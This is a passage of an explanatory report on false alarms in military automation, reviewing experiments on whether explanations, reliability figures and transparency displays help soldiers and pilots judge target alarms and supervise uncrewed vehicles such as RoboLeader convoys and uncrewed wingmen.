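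The Air Force plans to have 500 such aircraft by 2032, and the number each pilot directs will affect how well the pilot can handle false alarms. Trevithick (2026), in *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones*, reports proposals for three to eight wingmen per crewed fighter. If each wingman raised a false alarm every ten minutes, a pilot with three would receive one every 200 seconds, and a pilot with eight, every 75 seconds. Lt. Gen. Luke Cropsey, a senior Air Force acquisition officer, warned in December 2026 that the service risks drowning people in data once it connects all its sensors. He wants pilots' decisions to be relatively simple and largely intuitive. If the software achieves this by filtering out more alarms, it will also remove some alarms about real threats.

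### Time to check, risk and the cost of a manoeuvre

The machines in these studies differ in how quickly a person can check an alarm and in what happens if the machine is wrong.

| Machine | Time to check an alarm | Who a miss endangers | Cost of a needless manoeuvre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle with a driver | A few seconds, by looking at the road | The driver and people nearby | Lost time, or a collision from behind |
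| Unmanned truck in a convoy | Often none before it brakes | The truck, its cargo and people nearby | A delayed convoy that is easier to attack |
| F-16 with Auto-GCAS | Almost none | The pilot | An interrupted mission |
| Uncrewed wingman | Depends on the data link and the pilot's workload | The wingman and people who depend on it | Lost position, fuel or weapons |

A ground vehicle can usually stop when its software is unsure, and a person can then look at the supposed obstacle. A false alarm that stops the vehicle does fairly little harm on a quiet training ground but is dangerous under fire. An aircraft in flight cannot stop and must manoeuvre instead, which may leave it in a worse position. This helps explain why the designers of Auto-GCAS put so much effort into making the system wait before intervening, and why drivers in a simulator tolerated needless requests to take over.

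The person who decides whether to use a machine may be safe from its mistakes. An F-16 pilot who switches off Auto-GCAS gives up protection for their own life. A soldier who supervises an unmanned truck from a distance is in less danger than a driver would be if the truck hits a rock, but may still have to deal with every needless stop. The soldier therefore has more reason to want a high alarm threshold, even if the truck then misses more obstacles.

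Removing the pilot also makes some accidents less harmful. A YFQ-42A wingman crashed shortly after take-off on 6 April 2026 because its autopilot miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity, according to Ryan's *YFQ-42A Back In Flight Test Program*. The aircraft was lost but nobody was hurt, and flights resumed after safety reviews and software changes. In combat, a wingman's mistake could still kill someone. If a fighter pilot relies on a wingman to watch for enemy aircraft and it chases one that does not exist, the pilot may be left unprotected.

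## Do explanations help people judge a target alarm?

In most experiments, explanations change how often people accept a system's output but do little to help them tell right outputs from wrong ones. An explanation is any information about why a system raised an alarm, how sure it is or when it tends to fail. Telling people how reliable a system is has worked somewhat better, mainly because it helps them decide how much to depend on the system overall.

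### The test an explanation must pass

A useful explanation leads an operator to accept more true alarms and fewer false ones. If the operator accepts more of both, or fewer of both, the explanation has only changed how much they trust the alarms.

Suppose a system raises 100 alarms, and 60 of them are real. The table shows three invented outcomes of adding an explanation, with the operator's sensitivity (d′) in the last column.

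| | True alarms accepted (of 60) | False alarms accepted (of 40) | Correct decisions (of 100) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 48 | 16 | 72 | 1.1 |
| Operator judges better | 54 | 8 | 86 | 2.1 |
| Operator trusts more | 54 | 23 | 71 | 1.1 |
| Operator trusts less | 36 | 8 | 68 | 1.1 |

The "judges better" and "trusts more" explanations would score the same in a trial that counted only real targets, because the operator accepts 54 real targets with either. The total number of correct decisions can also mislead, because it depends on the system's PPV. If 90 of the 100 alarms were real, the same increase in trust would raise the number of correct decisions from 78 to about 85. If only 15 were real, as with Cazares's cargo scanner, the number would fall from 63 to about 50. Testers therefore have to report acceptance of true and false alarms separately.

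More trust can still help if operators were ignoring alarms they should have checked. But a commander could get the same result by ordering them to check every alarm.

### How the main kinds of explanation work

The simplest explanation is the confidence score the software has already calculated. A graded alarm sorts these scores into bands. *Not all information is equal* (Du, Huang and Yang, 2019) gives the example of a system that issues a "warning" when a target is likely and a "caution" when one is less likely.

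Suppose the cargo scanner, which raises 90 true alarms and 500 false ones, had a second, higher threshold, and 60 of the bombs and 40 of the harmless items scored above it. If alarms above that threshold were labelled "warning" and the rest "caution", a warning would be right 60% of the time (60 ÷ 100) and a caution 6% of the time (30 ÷ 490). Staff who are short of time could open the "warning" crates first, which an ordinary alarm would not let them do. But the labels depend on the model's scores, and in unfamiliar conditions a model can give high scores to many harmless items.

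A heat map colours the parts of an image that most influenced the score. One way to make it is to cover each small patch of the image in turn, run the software again and record how far the score falls. If covering the turret lowers the score for "tank" from 0.9 to 0.3, the turret gets a bright colour. A patch of sky stays dark if covering it doesn't change the score. Faster methods use the network's equations to calculate how much each pixel affects the score.

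A heat map shows which pixels influenced a detector's label. It can expose a detector that relies on the background, because the bright area will lie on the ground beside the vehicle. But it doesn't show whether those pixels justify the label, so it can look sensible even when the detection is wrong. If the software labels a farm truck a rocket launcher, the bright area may cover the truck's long bed, where an analyst would look for launch tubes.

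Software can also display training images similar to the one that raised the alarm. Before a network assigns a label, it turns the image into a list of numbers. The software compares this list with the lists for the training images and shows the closest matches. An operator has reason to doubt an alarm if the matches look nothing like the object on the screen or carry several different labels. However, the search always returns something, and a convincing decoy will match images of real targets. If someone mislabelled a truck in the training set, that image may appear as support for the same mistake.

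An explanation might list matched features, such as "tracks, turret, long barrel". Software that compares images with templates, or has a separate detector for each part, can take this list from its own calculations. A language model can also write one, but its text may not reflect how the detector reached its score. Both kinds of list give the operator specific claims to check. If the "barrel" is a fallen tree, the alarm is probably false. The list doesn't help when targets and non-targets share the same features, as an enemy's T-72 and an ally's do.

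Engineers can also test a system in many conditions and tell operators where it fails, for example that it often mistakes houses for tanks beyond 800 metres. Operators then know to check distant targets more carefully. But they still do not know which of those alarms are false, and they learn only about the failures that the tests revealed.

### Telling people why an aid makes mistakes

In *The role of trust in automation reliance* (2003), Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues tested this last kind of explanation in three studies with students at Cameron University. The students looked at slides of terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army base, and decided whether each one showed a camouflaged soldier. An automated aid also gave an answer for each slide.

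The students trusted the aid at first. After they saw it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the experimenters had told them why the aid might err. This explanation increased both trust and dependence, which corrected unfair distrust of reliable aids but also encouraged students to trust and depend on unreliable ones.

A likely reason is that an error with a known cause looks like an exception rather than a sign that the whole system is bad. Knowing the cause also gave students no new way to tell whether the aid's verdict on a particular slide was wrong, unless they could recognise the conditions that mislead it.

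More specific warnings may not help much either. In the five experiments of *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, people looked for a letter T among Ls. In four of them, boxes on the image imitated the output of a machine-learning model. Warning people to watch for a particular type of error had very little effect on their performance. They found the model's false alarms easier to spot than its misses, probably because a box shows exactly where to look. In many cases, they overlooked more of the model's errors when it was accurate overall.

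### Canadian studies of a friend-or-foe device

Telling people how often a system is right can help them rely on it the right amount. Bryant (2009), in *Combat Identification (15au)*, summarises three Canadian experiments on a device meant to stop soldiers from shooting their own side. A unit on the soldier's rifle sends a laser query, and a unit on a friendly soldier's helmet replies. In the experiments, the device was always right when it identified someone as friendly. If no reply came, it reported "unknown", which could mean an enemy, a civilian or a friend whose unit was not working.

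The more often friendly units fail, the less a soldier should treat "unknown" as a sign of an enemy. Suppose a soldier meets 50 enemies, 50 friends and no civilians. If one friendly unit in five fails, "unknown" appears for 50 enemies and 10 friends, so it indicates an enemy 83% of the time. If half the units fail, it appears for 50 enemies and 25 friends, and the figure drops to 67%.

Wang, Jamieson and Hollands used this logic to measure dependence. They compared each participant's threshold for shooting with the best possible one, which they calculated from the share of enemies and the points at stake. If shooting a friend is as bad as sparing an enemy, a soldier who sees "unknown" should shoot when the target's appearance has a likelihood ratio above 10 ÷ 50, or 0.2, with the more reliable device. With the less reliable one, the threshold is 25 ÷ 50, or 0.5. Someone who used 0.2 for both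 would depend too much on the less reliable device. In a real war, shooting a friend would usually be the worse error, so both thresholds would be higher.

Half of the participants were told how often "unknown" meant an enemy, and the rest had to judge this from experience. People found it hard to estimate the device's reliability, but those who knew the true figure trusted and used the device appropriately. Knowing the figure improved their threshold for shooting, not their ability to tell a friend from an enemy.

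In another of the experiments, the researchers varied how people activated the device and the form of its feedback. This changed how much people trusted the device but generally not how much they depended on it, so trust ratings from a simulated device may not apply to the real one.

Neyedli, Jamieson and Hollands then compared four ways of displaying the reliability figure. They used either a pie chart or a mesh that became dimmer and more broken as reliability fell, and showed each either as part of the device's identification signal or separately from it. People depended on the device more appropriately when the reliability display was part of the signal, and they told friends from enemies better with the mesh. The mesh result is more encouraging because the test requires better discrimination. Perhaps people could read the mesh at a glance and spend more time looking at the target. Bryant's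 summary gives no effect sizes, so it is hard to judge how much the display would matter in combat.

Canadian researchers later studied software that draws yellow boxes around targets in a rifle sight. According to a Motherboard article, participants stood among screens with a modified rifle. The researchers told them how reliable the aid was, usually between 50% and 100%, and how likely it was to detect soldiers rather than civilians. Justin Hollands said people who knew about this bias were more likely to identify targets in line with it. They also detected targets much better with the aid than without it, whatever its bias.

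Greg Jamieson, who worked on the studies, concluded that such an aid does not have to be perfect if soldiers understand its limits. The results only partly support this, because following an aid's known bias is different from catching its errors. Experimenters also know exactly how reliable their simulated aid is, but an army can only estimate the reliability of a real one.

### Which reliability figure to give

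Some figures are easier to use than others. Du and colleagues had 60 students steer simulated drones with a joystick while looking for people in photographs from the drones. A detector announced "Danger" when it found someone. Students couldn't see the steering display and the photographs at the same time, so they had to stop steering to check the photographs. The photographs contained a person in 30% of the trials.

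Each student completed 50 trials with a less reliable detector and 50 with a more reliable one. The researchers told one group the detector's overall accuracy, another its positive and negative predictive values (PPV and NPV), and another its probability of detection (Pd) and the share of empty scenes in which it gave no alarm. These are the results for the less reliable detector, which made 11 false alarms and two misses.

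| | Overall accuracy | PPV and NPV | Pd and correct silences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figures given | 74% | 54% and 92% | 87% and 69% |
| Alarms reported without checking | 32% | 18% | 33% |
| Silences left unchecked | 47% | 84% | 38% |
| People detected or ruled out correctly | 84% | 86% | 85% |
| Average score per trial (out of 15) | 10.6 | 11.0 | 9.9 |

Students who knew the NPV relied much more on the detector's silence. Differences in how the three groups treated alarms could be due to chance, and the groups were about equally accurate. Across both detectors, students with the Pd figures had the lowest total scores, mainly because they steered worse. The best figures therefore helped people divide their attention but did not help them recognise false alarms.

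Students given the Pd figures could not easily work out the PPV, because the researchers did not tell anyone how common targets were. Even a correct PPV is the same for every alarm, so a student who knows that 54% of alarms are real still has to look at the photographs to find out which ones are.

The students' higher scores are the better evidence that telling them the NPV helped. Du and colleagues argue that relying on 84% of silences was nearly ideal because 92% of silences were right. This argument is weak because students could not know which 8% were misses, so the best policy was to check every silence or none, depending on whether a check was worthwhile.

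Earlier studies reviewed by Du and colleagues had mixed results. In one, people supervised four drones that labelled targets as friendly or hostile, and they performed better when they knew how often the labels were right. In another, rings on a sonar display showed how likely each echo was to be a target, but people became no better at telling targets from noise. Similarly, Knocton and colleagues' volunteers trusted a mine-detection aid more when they knew its alarm setting, but were no better at finding mines. In studies of graded alarms, people generally trusted and followed the higher grades more, as intended.

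### Showing uncertainty above a target

A display can also show the software's confidence level for the particular person or vehicle in view. Gardony, Whitig and Okano (2024) tested this for the US Army in *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition*. They used virtual reality to simulate an augmented-reality headset, which adds graphics to a soldier's view. Thirty-six active-duty soldiers took part, and the analysis included 29 of them.

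In each trial, a figure in camouflage walked towards the participant from 50 or 75 metres away, and the participant had to call it friendly or enemy. The researchers blended the friendly and enemy camouflage patterns in different proportions, so some figures were easy to identify and others nearly impossible. Participants also had to watch the windows of nearby buildings for a civilian.

In one block of trials, participants saw only a box around the figure. In the other two, the display also showed a threat estimate above the box, from 0 (certainly friendly) to 100 (certainly enemy). The estimate appeared as either a bar or a row of ten dots, so an estimate of 75 filled three-quarters of the bar or eight of the dots. The researchers chose dots because many people understand "8 out of 10" better than a percentage. The estimate changed ten times a second. It fluctuated while the figure was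 far away, then became steadier and more accurate as the figure approached.

Neither display clearly changed the overall error rate. The interesting result was for figures in unblended camouflage. The table omits the bar, whose published results appear to contain a misprint.

| Distance and display | "Enemy" calls that were wrong | "Friendly" calls that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Near, box only | 10% | 34% |
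| Near, with dots | 5% | 28% |
| Far, box only | 18% | 38% |
| Far, with dots | 33% | 37% |

When soldiers saw only a box, they were cautious about calling anyone an enemy, so their "enemy" calls were wrong less often than their "friendly" calls. Gardony and colleagues attribute this caution to military training in avoiding friendly fire. For distant figures, the caution disappeared when soldiers had either the bar or the dots. The researchers conclude that soldiers trust such a display more when they cannot see the target well.

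That may be right, but the extra trust does not seem to have helped. The gap closed because more "enemy" calls were wrong, not because the "friendly" calls improved. In combat, a wrong "enemy" call can lead a soldier to shoot someone on their own side. Soldiers answered after 3.3 seconds on average, when the estimate for a distant figure may still have been poor, so they may have relied on the display most when it was least accurate.

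The evidence for this is weak. The 95% intervals for the two "enemy" figures at long range overlap (6% to 34% with the box only and 20% to 47% with dots), so the increase could be due to chance. The analysis also doesn't separate trials in which the estimate pointed to the right answer from trials in which it pointed to the wrong one, so we can't tell whether soldiers followed good estimates more than bad ones.

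### Recent experiments on wrong AI advice

Studies outside the military have measured people's reliance on correct and incorrect AI answers separately, and have mostly found that explanations don't help people tell the two apart. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises an experiment in which a language model's explanations made people rely more on both its correct and its incorrect answers.

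Researchers tested three ways to make people more careful with AI advice: a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of words the model was unsure of, and advice that only hinted at the answer. The 400 participants worked on logic problems and estimated numbers from images. All three methods reduced acceptance of wrong advice in at least some settings, but they generally did not improve people's choices about when to follow the AI. Some participants became more confident after choosing badly.

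*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that written explanations improved how people relied on an AI overall, but did not clearly help them correct its errors. The AI gave either one combined verdict or separate verdicts for different types of data. Explanations increased the share of trials in which people relied on the AI appropriately by 2.1 percentage points with combined verdicts and 3.8 with separate ones. But when the AI was wrong, people corrected it in 40.0% of trials without an explanation and 37.7% with one, a difference that could be due to chance. The overall improvement therefore came from people following correct advice more often.

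In one experiment, people were less likely to correct wrong advice when the verdict was split into parts. Designers of target displays might expect the opposite, because an operator who sees separate verdicts from a camera and a radar can notice when they disagree. The experiment did not involve target alarms, but its result is a reason to test such a display before soldiers use it.

Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies with 19,774 participants. They found that explanations may make a system more acceptable to users but are often not enough to improve users' decisions or reduce automation bias. Explanations that are too technical, too demanding or too simple can strengthen misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals who know little about AI.

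The review covers fields such as healthcare and law, so its conclusions may not all apply to a gunner with three seconds to decide. It also excluded conference papers, where computer scientists publish much of their work on explanations. It selected studies of automation bias and over-reliance, so it is a better guide to whether explanations stop people from accepting wrong advice than to whether they stop people from rejecting correct advice.

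### Evidence that can contradict the alarm

Romeo and Conti recommend explanations that get people to check the output for themselves. *Show me the evidence* (2026) similarly distinguishes remedies that help people understand the AI, such as a heat map, from those that encourage people to consider the evidence directly, such as a close-up of the suspected vehicle.

Some findings support showing people the evidence. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who used the AI's explanations more reported relying on the AI more, while those who used the underlying evidence more reported relying on the AI less. These links were fairly weak (the correlation for explanations was 0.26) and do not establish cause, since people who already distrust an AI may be more inclined to look at the evidence. In the language-model experiment where explanations raised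 reliance on all answers, people accepted fewer wrong answers when the AI cited sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

Useful evidence for judging a target alarm could be the original image at full quality, earlier video of the same object or a picture from another sensor. Each could show something that does not fit the label, such as a "rocket launcher" that was unloading hay ten minutes earlier. A heat map drawn on the same image gives the operator no new facts about the object.

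Checking evidence takes time, however. If an operator receives 1,000 alarms, an extra 30 seconds on each adds more than eight hours of work.

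## Do explanations help people supervise autonomous vehicles and aircraft?

Explanations have sometimes helped people supervise simulated vehicles, mainly when they pointed to a claim the person could check. In one convoy experiment, giving people a short reason cut the number of bad suggestions they accepted by about two-thirds, but adding one more detail undid most of that benefit.

### Watching a stream of actions

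An analyst judging a target alarm looks at one object and gives one answer, whereas a person supervising a vehicle watches a stream of actions and has to notice the one that needs a response. The supervisor may also be watching several vehicles while looking out for enemies and answering the radio.

The supervisor's job also depends on whether the system involves them before or after it acts. *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes a scale of automation on which the person has less control at each step. At one step, the system acts only if a person approves. At the next, it acts unless the person vetoes within a set time, and higher up it acts first and reports afterwards. The less people take part in the decisions, the more easily they lose track of what the system is doing.

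Explanations can cover only a machine's responses to things it has detected. A truck that stops at tall grass can report an obstacle, but it cannot warn its supervisor that it is heading for a ditch it has not detected.

In August 2016 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, announced a programme called Explainable AI to make intelligent systems easier for people to understand. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) cites the programme and a report by the Defense Science Board, a panel of Pentagon advisers. The report listed low observability and predictability among the barriers to trust in autonomous systems. But Konaev and colleagues found in 2021 that few US military research programmes on autonomy or AI directly studied trust between people and machines. Most tried to build features such as explanations into the machine.

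### The Army's three levels

The US Army Research Laboratory ran experiments with people, using a model of what a machine should show its supervisor. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) bases the model on an older theory of situation awareness, which means perceiving your surroundings, understanding them and anticipating what will happen next. The last column below gives examples for a hypothetical ground robot that has stopped because its lidar misidentified tall grass as a wall.

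| Level | What the machine shows | What the robot might display |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its state, goal and planned action | Stopped on the north track. Planning a detour to the east. |
| 2 | Its reasons and the constraints it considered | Solid object 8 metres ahead, detected by lidar only. |
| 3 | The outcome it expects and how uncertain it is | Detour adds 6 minutes. 40% chance that the object is passable. |

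At level 1, the soldier knows that the robot has stopped but can't tell whether it should have. Level 2 gives them something to check. If the camera shows only grass where the lidar reports a solid object, there is probably no real obstacle. Level 3 helps them decide whether checking is worth the time.

Suppose the detour costs six minutes, and driving into a real obstacle costs an hour because someone has to recover the robot. Let r be the probability that the obstacle is real, and suppose a check takes c minutes and always gives the right answer. The expected costs in minutes are:

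drive on = 60 × r

take the detour = 6

check first = c + 6 × r

If the soldier can check by looking at the camera for half a minute, checking is the best choice whenever r is between about 1% and 92%. The robot's estimate hardly matters, because nearly any value leads to the same decision. If the soldier has to walk over, which takes five minutes, the estimate is much more useful, because checking is best only when r is between about 9% and 17%. Below that range the soldier should tell the robot to drive on, and above it the soldier should accept the detour.

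Chen and colleagues write that a person need not use the levels in order. Someone short of time may need only the planned action and the expected outcome (levels 1 and 3). They also write that more information should not always raise trust, since a display that shows a machine is unreliable should lower it. They expect more information to create more work for the person reading it, unless the machine also takes over some of the calculation.

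The model specifies what information to show, but that information can be wrong because the robot's reasons and uncertainty estimates come from the same software that mistook the grass for a wall. If that software assigns high confidence to its mistake, level 3 will show low uncertainty and encourage the soldier to accept the detour.

### The robotic squad member

One of the Army's test cases was a simulated robotic mule that carried supplies for soldiers on foot and chose for itself whether to move on, go around an obstacle or seek cover. In *Using Agent Transparency To Support Situation Awareness Of The Autonomous Squad Member* (Selkowitz, Lakhmani and Chen, 2017), 60 people monitored the robot while looking for threats in a virtual environment. Each person used all four versions of its display. The first showed basic information such as the robot's location and resources. The second added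 the main reason for the robot's actions, the third predictions, and the fourth uncertainty.

People understood the robot's reasons better with the third display than with the second, and they predicted its future state better than with either of the first two. They also trusted it more. Adding information about uncertainty brought no further gain, and workload did not differ among the four displays. *Agent Transparency And The Autonomous Squad Member* (Selkowitz, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2016), an earlier study of the same robot, also found no difference in workload.

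The awareness scores are weaker evidence than they seem, because a higher score may mean only that people had read the answer on the screen. Some of the test questions asked about the robot's future state, and the third display showed the robot's predictions, such as how much of its resources it would use.

The participants also did not have to decide whether to overrule the robot. A soldier who can explain why the robot stopped may still accept a needless detour. Higher trust is beneficial only if the robot was reliable enough to justify it, which the experiment did not examine.

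### A planning aid for several vehicles

A second group of studies did require a decision. *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado and colleagues, 2016) had people defend a simulated base with a mixed team of uncrewed vehicles. For each mission, a planning aid offered a first and a second choice. Its first choice was wrong in three missions out of eight because it did not account for outside information, such as intelligence reports or the commander's intent. Someone who always took the first choice would be right 62.5% of the time.

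Each person completed eight missions with the basic plans, eight with the aid's reasons added, and eight with both its reasons and its uncertainty added. One uncertainty message was that the effect of fog on a vehicle's speed was unknown. People performed better with each addition, and neither their response times nor their workload rose.

Most of the increase in accepting correct plans came from showing people the reasons. In *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, a review for Australia's defence department, Bhaskara (2017) reports that people accepted about 76% of the correct plans without the reasons, 87% with them, and 89% when they also saw the uncertainty. The 2018 review of the Army's experiments adds that people were also best at rejecting wrong plans with the fullest display, so they seem to have judged the plans better rather than just trusting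 them more.

In this study, "uncertainty" also represented all of level 3. *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2016) separated predictions from uncertainty in a similar task. One display gave reasons, another added the predicted success of each plan, and a third added what was uncertain and what the aid had assumed instead. For example, the length of a search might be uncertain, and the aid might assume that the missing man would be found quickly.

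People again performed best with the fullest display, but this time they took significantly longer to respond. They also seemed to find the display with uncertainty less usable. Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2017) warn in *Insights Into Human-Agent Teaming* that showing uncertainty may also lower trust. Lower trust could be an improvement if the planner is often wrong.

The uncertainty messages may have helped here and not with the robotic mule because people here could act on them. Someone choosing between two plans can prefer the one that does not depend on a doubtful assumption, while monitoring a robot involves no such decision.

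### The RoboLeader convoys

Experiments by Wright and colleagues come closest to testing whether an explanation stops people from following bad advice. Participants guided a simulated convoy of one crewed vehicle, an uncrewed ground vehicle and a drone. Software called RoboLeader suggested a change of route when it received information about a possible hazard ahead. Over three missions of about half an hour each, RoboLeader made 18 suggestions, six of them wrong.

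People could catch incorrect reports because their commander sent messages about whether the reported activity was actually there. They also had to pick out messages meant for other units, answer questions and look for enemies on several camera feeds. A message arrived about every 30 seconds.

Each experiment had 60 participants in three groups of 20. The first group learned only that RoboLeader recommended a change. The second also learned the reason, such as dense fog, and the third learned both the reason and the age of the report behind it, such as one hour. In the second experiment, the map also showed hazards on the alternative route, and longer explanations described how RoboLeader had weighed each hazard.

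| | No reason | Reason | Reason and age of report |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First experiment** | | | |
| Wrong suggestions accepted (of 6) | 3.25 | 1.14 | 2.65 |
| Right suggestions rejected (of 12) | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.75 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.4 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| Decision time | 7.6 s | 7.5 s | 8.1 s |
| Trust (12 to 84) | 58.6 | 54.4 | 61.6 |
| **Second experiment** | | | |
| Wrong suggestions accepted (of 6) | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.50 |
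| Right suggestions rejected (of 12) | 3.75 | 3.80 | 3.10 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Decision time | 10.9 s | 12.5 s | 12.5 s |
| Trust (12 to 84) | 51.0 | 51.8 | 52.0 |

The sensitivity figures are rough, because they come from the group averages in the rows above them.

In the first experiment, the reason passed the test for a useful explanation because people accepted far fewer wrong suggestions and rejected hardly any more of the right ones. But everyone could already see the hazard as an icon on the map, so the reason added little new information. It probably helped by showing people which of the commander's messages to compare with the suggestion.

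People who also saw the age of the report accepted more than twice as many wrong suggestions as people who saw only the reason, even though the age should have been useful too. Wright and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity, because fog reported an hour ago may or may not have cleared, and nothing in the message showed which. When people couldn't interpret the age, they apparently just followed the software.

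The group that saw only the reason made the best decisions but gave RoboLeader the lowest scores for trust and usability. It trusted RoboLeader significantly less than the group that also saw the report's age did, although the difference in trust from the group with no reason could be due to chance. A developer who asked soldiers which version they trusted most would probably have chosen one that led them to accept more bad advice.

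Individual participants also differed widely from the averages. Eight participants in the first experiment accepted all six wrong suggestions, and six of those eight had received no reason for the suggestions. Some people checked RoboLeader without prompting, while others hardly checked it at all.

In the second experiment, the explanations made no significant difference. People who received no reason accepted only one wrong suggestion on average, compared with more than three in the first experiment. Wright and colleagues conclude that knowing more about the surroundings can make up for some of the problems with explanations. But people also rejected four times as many right suggestions as before, so their ability to tell right suggestions from wrong ones barely changed. The fuller map seems to have made them more sceptical instead. The two experiments are not closely comparable, because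 different people took part and the extra hazards may have made the right answer harder to find.

*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* adds that in the second experiment the explanations mostly hurt people whose questionnaire answers suggested they were prone to complacency, and did little for anyone else. Bhaskara describes another case of too much information, in which people chose among three routes for a team of soldiers on foot. Performance got worse when the display also predicted how each route would affect the resources needed for the mission.

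### Before or after the vehicle acts

RoboLeader and the planning aid both waited for a person to decide. A vehicle that brakes by itself may act before a person can decide, so the usefulness of its explanation depends on when the person receives it.

An explanation before the action lets the person prevent a mistake, but only if there is enough time to take over. In a driving simulator described earlier, drivers took about 4.5 seconds to take over after a correct warning. A car at 70 km/h covers almost 90 metres in that time. If a two-second explanation comes first, the car covers about 126 metres, so its sensors must detect the obstacle from at least that far away. A supply truck at 20 km/h needs only 25 metres, or 36 with the explanation, so a slow convoy has more time for an explanation than a car on a main road.

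A good warning can include the reason without taking longer. The takeover requests in the University of Michigan's driving experiment named a stopped vehicle, which told drivers what to look for instead of leaving them to search for the problem.

An explanation given after the action can shorten a needless stop, though it can't prevent one. A supervisor who learns that a truck stopped for tall grass can restart it at once instead of inspecting the brakes. An explanation can also help preserve trust after a surprise. In a virtual military mission with 82 participants, a robot left its planned path to reach the goal another way. Trust fell when the robot gave no explanation and stayed stable when it gave one. Stable trust is an advantage only if the robot was right to leave the path, because explaining a mistake could preserve trust that ought to fall.

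Some explanations can be given long before the vehicle sets off. Konaev and colleagues give the example of a soldier in a partly uncrewed convoy who needs to know what the other trucks will do if they meet an obstacle. They suggest that the soldier should be able to ask the system such what-if questions and get answers in ordinary language. A driver who knows that the truck behind always brakes for an unidentified object, and never swerves, can keep a suitable distance without having to read anything while driving.

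Pilots depend even more on this kind of preparation. When the F-16's ground collision avoidance system acts, there is no time for a verbal explanation, so pilots rely on knowing in advance what it will do and on the converging arrowheads on their display.

### When reading takes too long

Studies differ on whether explanations slow people down or add to their workload. Mercado and colleagues found neither effect, while Stowers and colleagues found slower responses. In an experiment by Helldin and colleagues, described in the 2018 review of the Army's work, people classified targets with an automated aid. Information about the accuracy and uncertainty of the aid's sensors improved their performance, but they decided more slowly and reported more workload.

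The RoboLeader experiments understate how much reading explanations distracts people from watching for enemies. Participants had 15 seconds to acknowledge a suggestion, and then the simulation paused until they made a decision, so they could not miss an enemy while reading about conditions such as fog. On a real road, the convoy would keep moving and enemies could appear while the operator read.

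The truck in an earlier example stopped for ten false obstacles and two real ones on a trip of about 40 minutes, so someone supervising four such trucks would have to deal with 48 stops. At 12.5 seconds each, the decision time with explanations in the second RoboLeader experiment, the stops would take ten minutes, or a quarter of the trip. At 7.5 seconds each, the decision time with short reasons in the first experiment, they would take six minutes. The shorter message would leave four more minutes for watching the road, and it was also the one that improved decisions. Reducing false alarms would help more than either message, because even the best explanation of a needless stop takes time to read.

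Those seconds matter more to a pilot. In the earlier example of eight uncrewed wingmen and a false alarm every 75 seconds, spending 12.5 seconds on each alarm would take a sixth of the pilot's attention, when responding to a missile may take all of it. In a simulation meant to resemble aircrew coordination, 45 people directed drones by voice at three levels of transparency. The level made no difference to their performance or situation awareness. Pilots may gain more from a display they can take in at a glance, such as the F-16's arrowheads, than from explanations in words.

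Better explanations also may not make up for a supervisor's heavy workload. Wright, Lakhmani and Chen had 32 people work with a robot on a simulated search of a closed-off area, and varied the robot's communication style and the people's workload. Workload affected the people's performance more than communication style did. If an army has each soldier supervise more vehicles, the added work may therefore hurt performance more than a better display helps it.

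### Adjusting the display to the person

Since people differ so much, a machine could in principle explain more to those who trust it too much or too little and leave the rest alone. To do this, it has to estimate the person's trust while they work. Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRIDIT*, built such a system for a chatbot that helped with hiring, financial and legal questions. It calculates

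trust gap = estimated trust − estimated trustworthiness

with both estimates on a scale from 0 to 1. The estimate of trust combines the user's own ratings with how often they accept the chatbot's answers, and acceptance counts for about 85% of the total. The estimate of trustworthiness comes from an observer's notes on the chatbot's strengths and failures. If the gap passes a threshold in either direction, the user sees a warning and the system prompts the chatbot to change how it answers.

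Ding and colleagues tested the system in 15 sessions with 144 steps in all. The test was meant to find design faults, not to show that users made better decisions, and it found several. The system initially assessed the chatbot using a general benchmark rather than evidence about the task at hand. It did not step in sooner when the stakes were high, even though its thresholds were stricter for riskier tasks. When users trusted the chatbot too much, the system called for explanations, although correcting the answer had narrowed the gap in all six cases where someone tried it.

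The last of these faults is the most relevant to vehicles. If a truck keeps stopping for grass and its supervisor keeps accepting the stops, labelling the object as grass and sending the truck onward would help, but a more detailed account of the lidar data may not.

An estimate of trust based on acceptance would also be wrong for many supervisors. Suppose a soldier accepts nine in ten of a truck's stops, although only 17% of them are for real obstacles. The soldier would be rated as trusting the truck far too much, but may know exactly how often it is wrong and still prefer losing a minute to wrecking it. Distinguishing overtrust from caution would require information about how much harm a stop and a collision do, and about what the soldier believed.

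Letting supervisors choose how much information they see avoids the need to estimate their trust. In one experiment with uncrewed vehicles, people chose the fuller display for 41% of missions, and more often for missions they found difficult. But they used the automation no better than with a fixed display.

### Is trust the right thing to aim at?

Benk and Sokol think research on AI advice focuses too much on whether people trust the system to the right degree. They argue that trusting a machine is only one way to handle uncertainty. A person can also follow a rule, proceed in small steps or wait for more information. In their example, a hiker reaches a fork in the trail with a storm coming. An AI correctly recommends the shorter path, but the path has no shelter, and the hiker slips on wet ground and is hurt. The hiker trusted the AI to the right degree but was wrong to look for the shortest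 path.

They accept that calibrated trust is a sensible goal for well-defined problems, in which people know the possible outcomes. A stopped robot often presents such a problem, because either there is a wall in the grass or there isn't. A soldier who knows how often the robot is right can decide whether to check.

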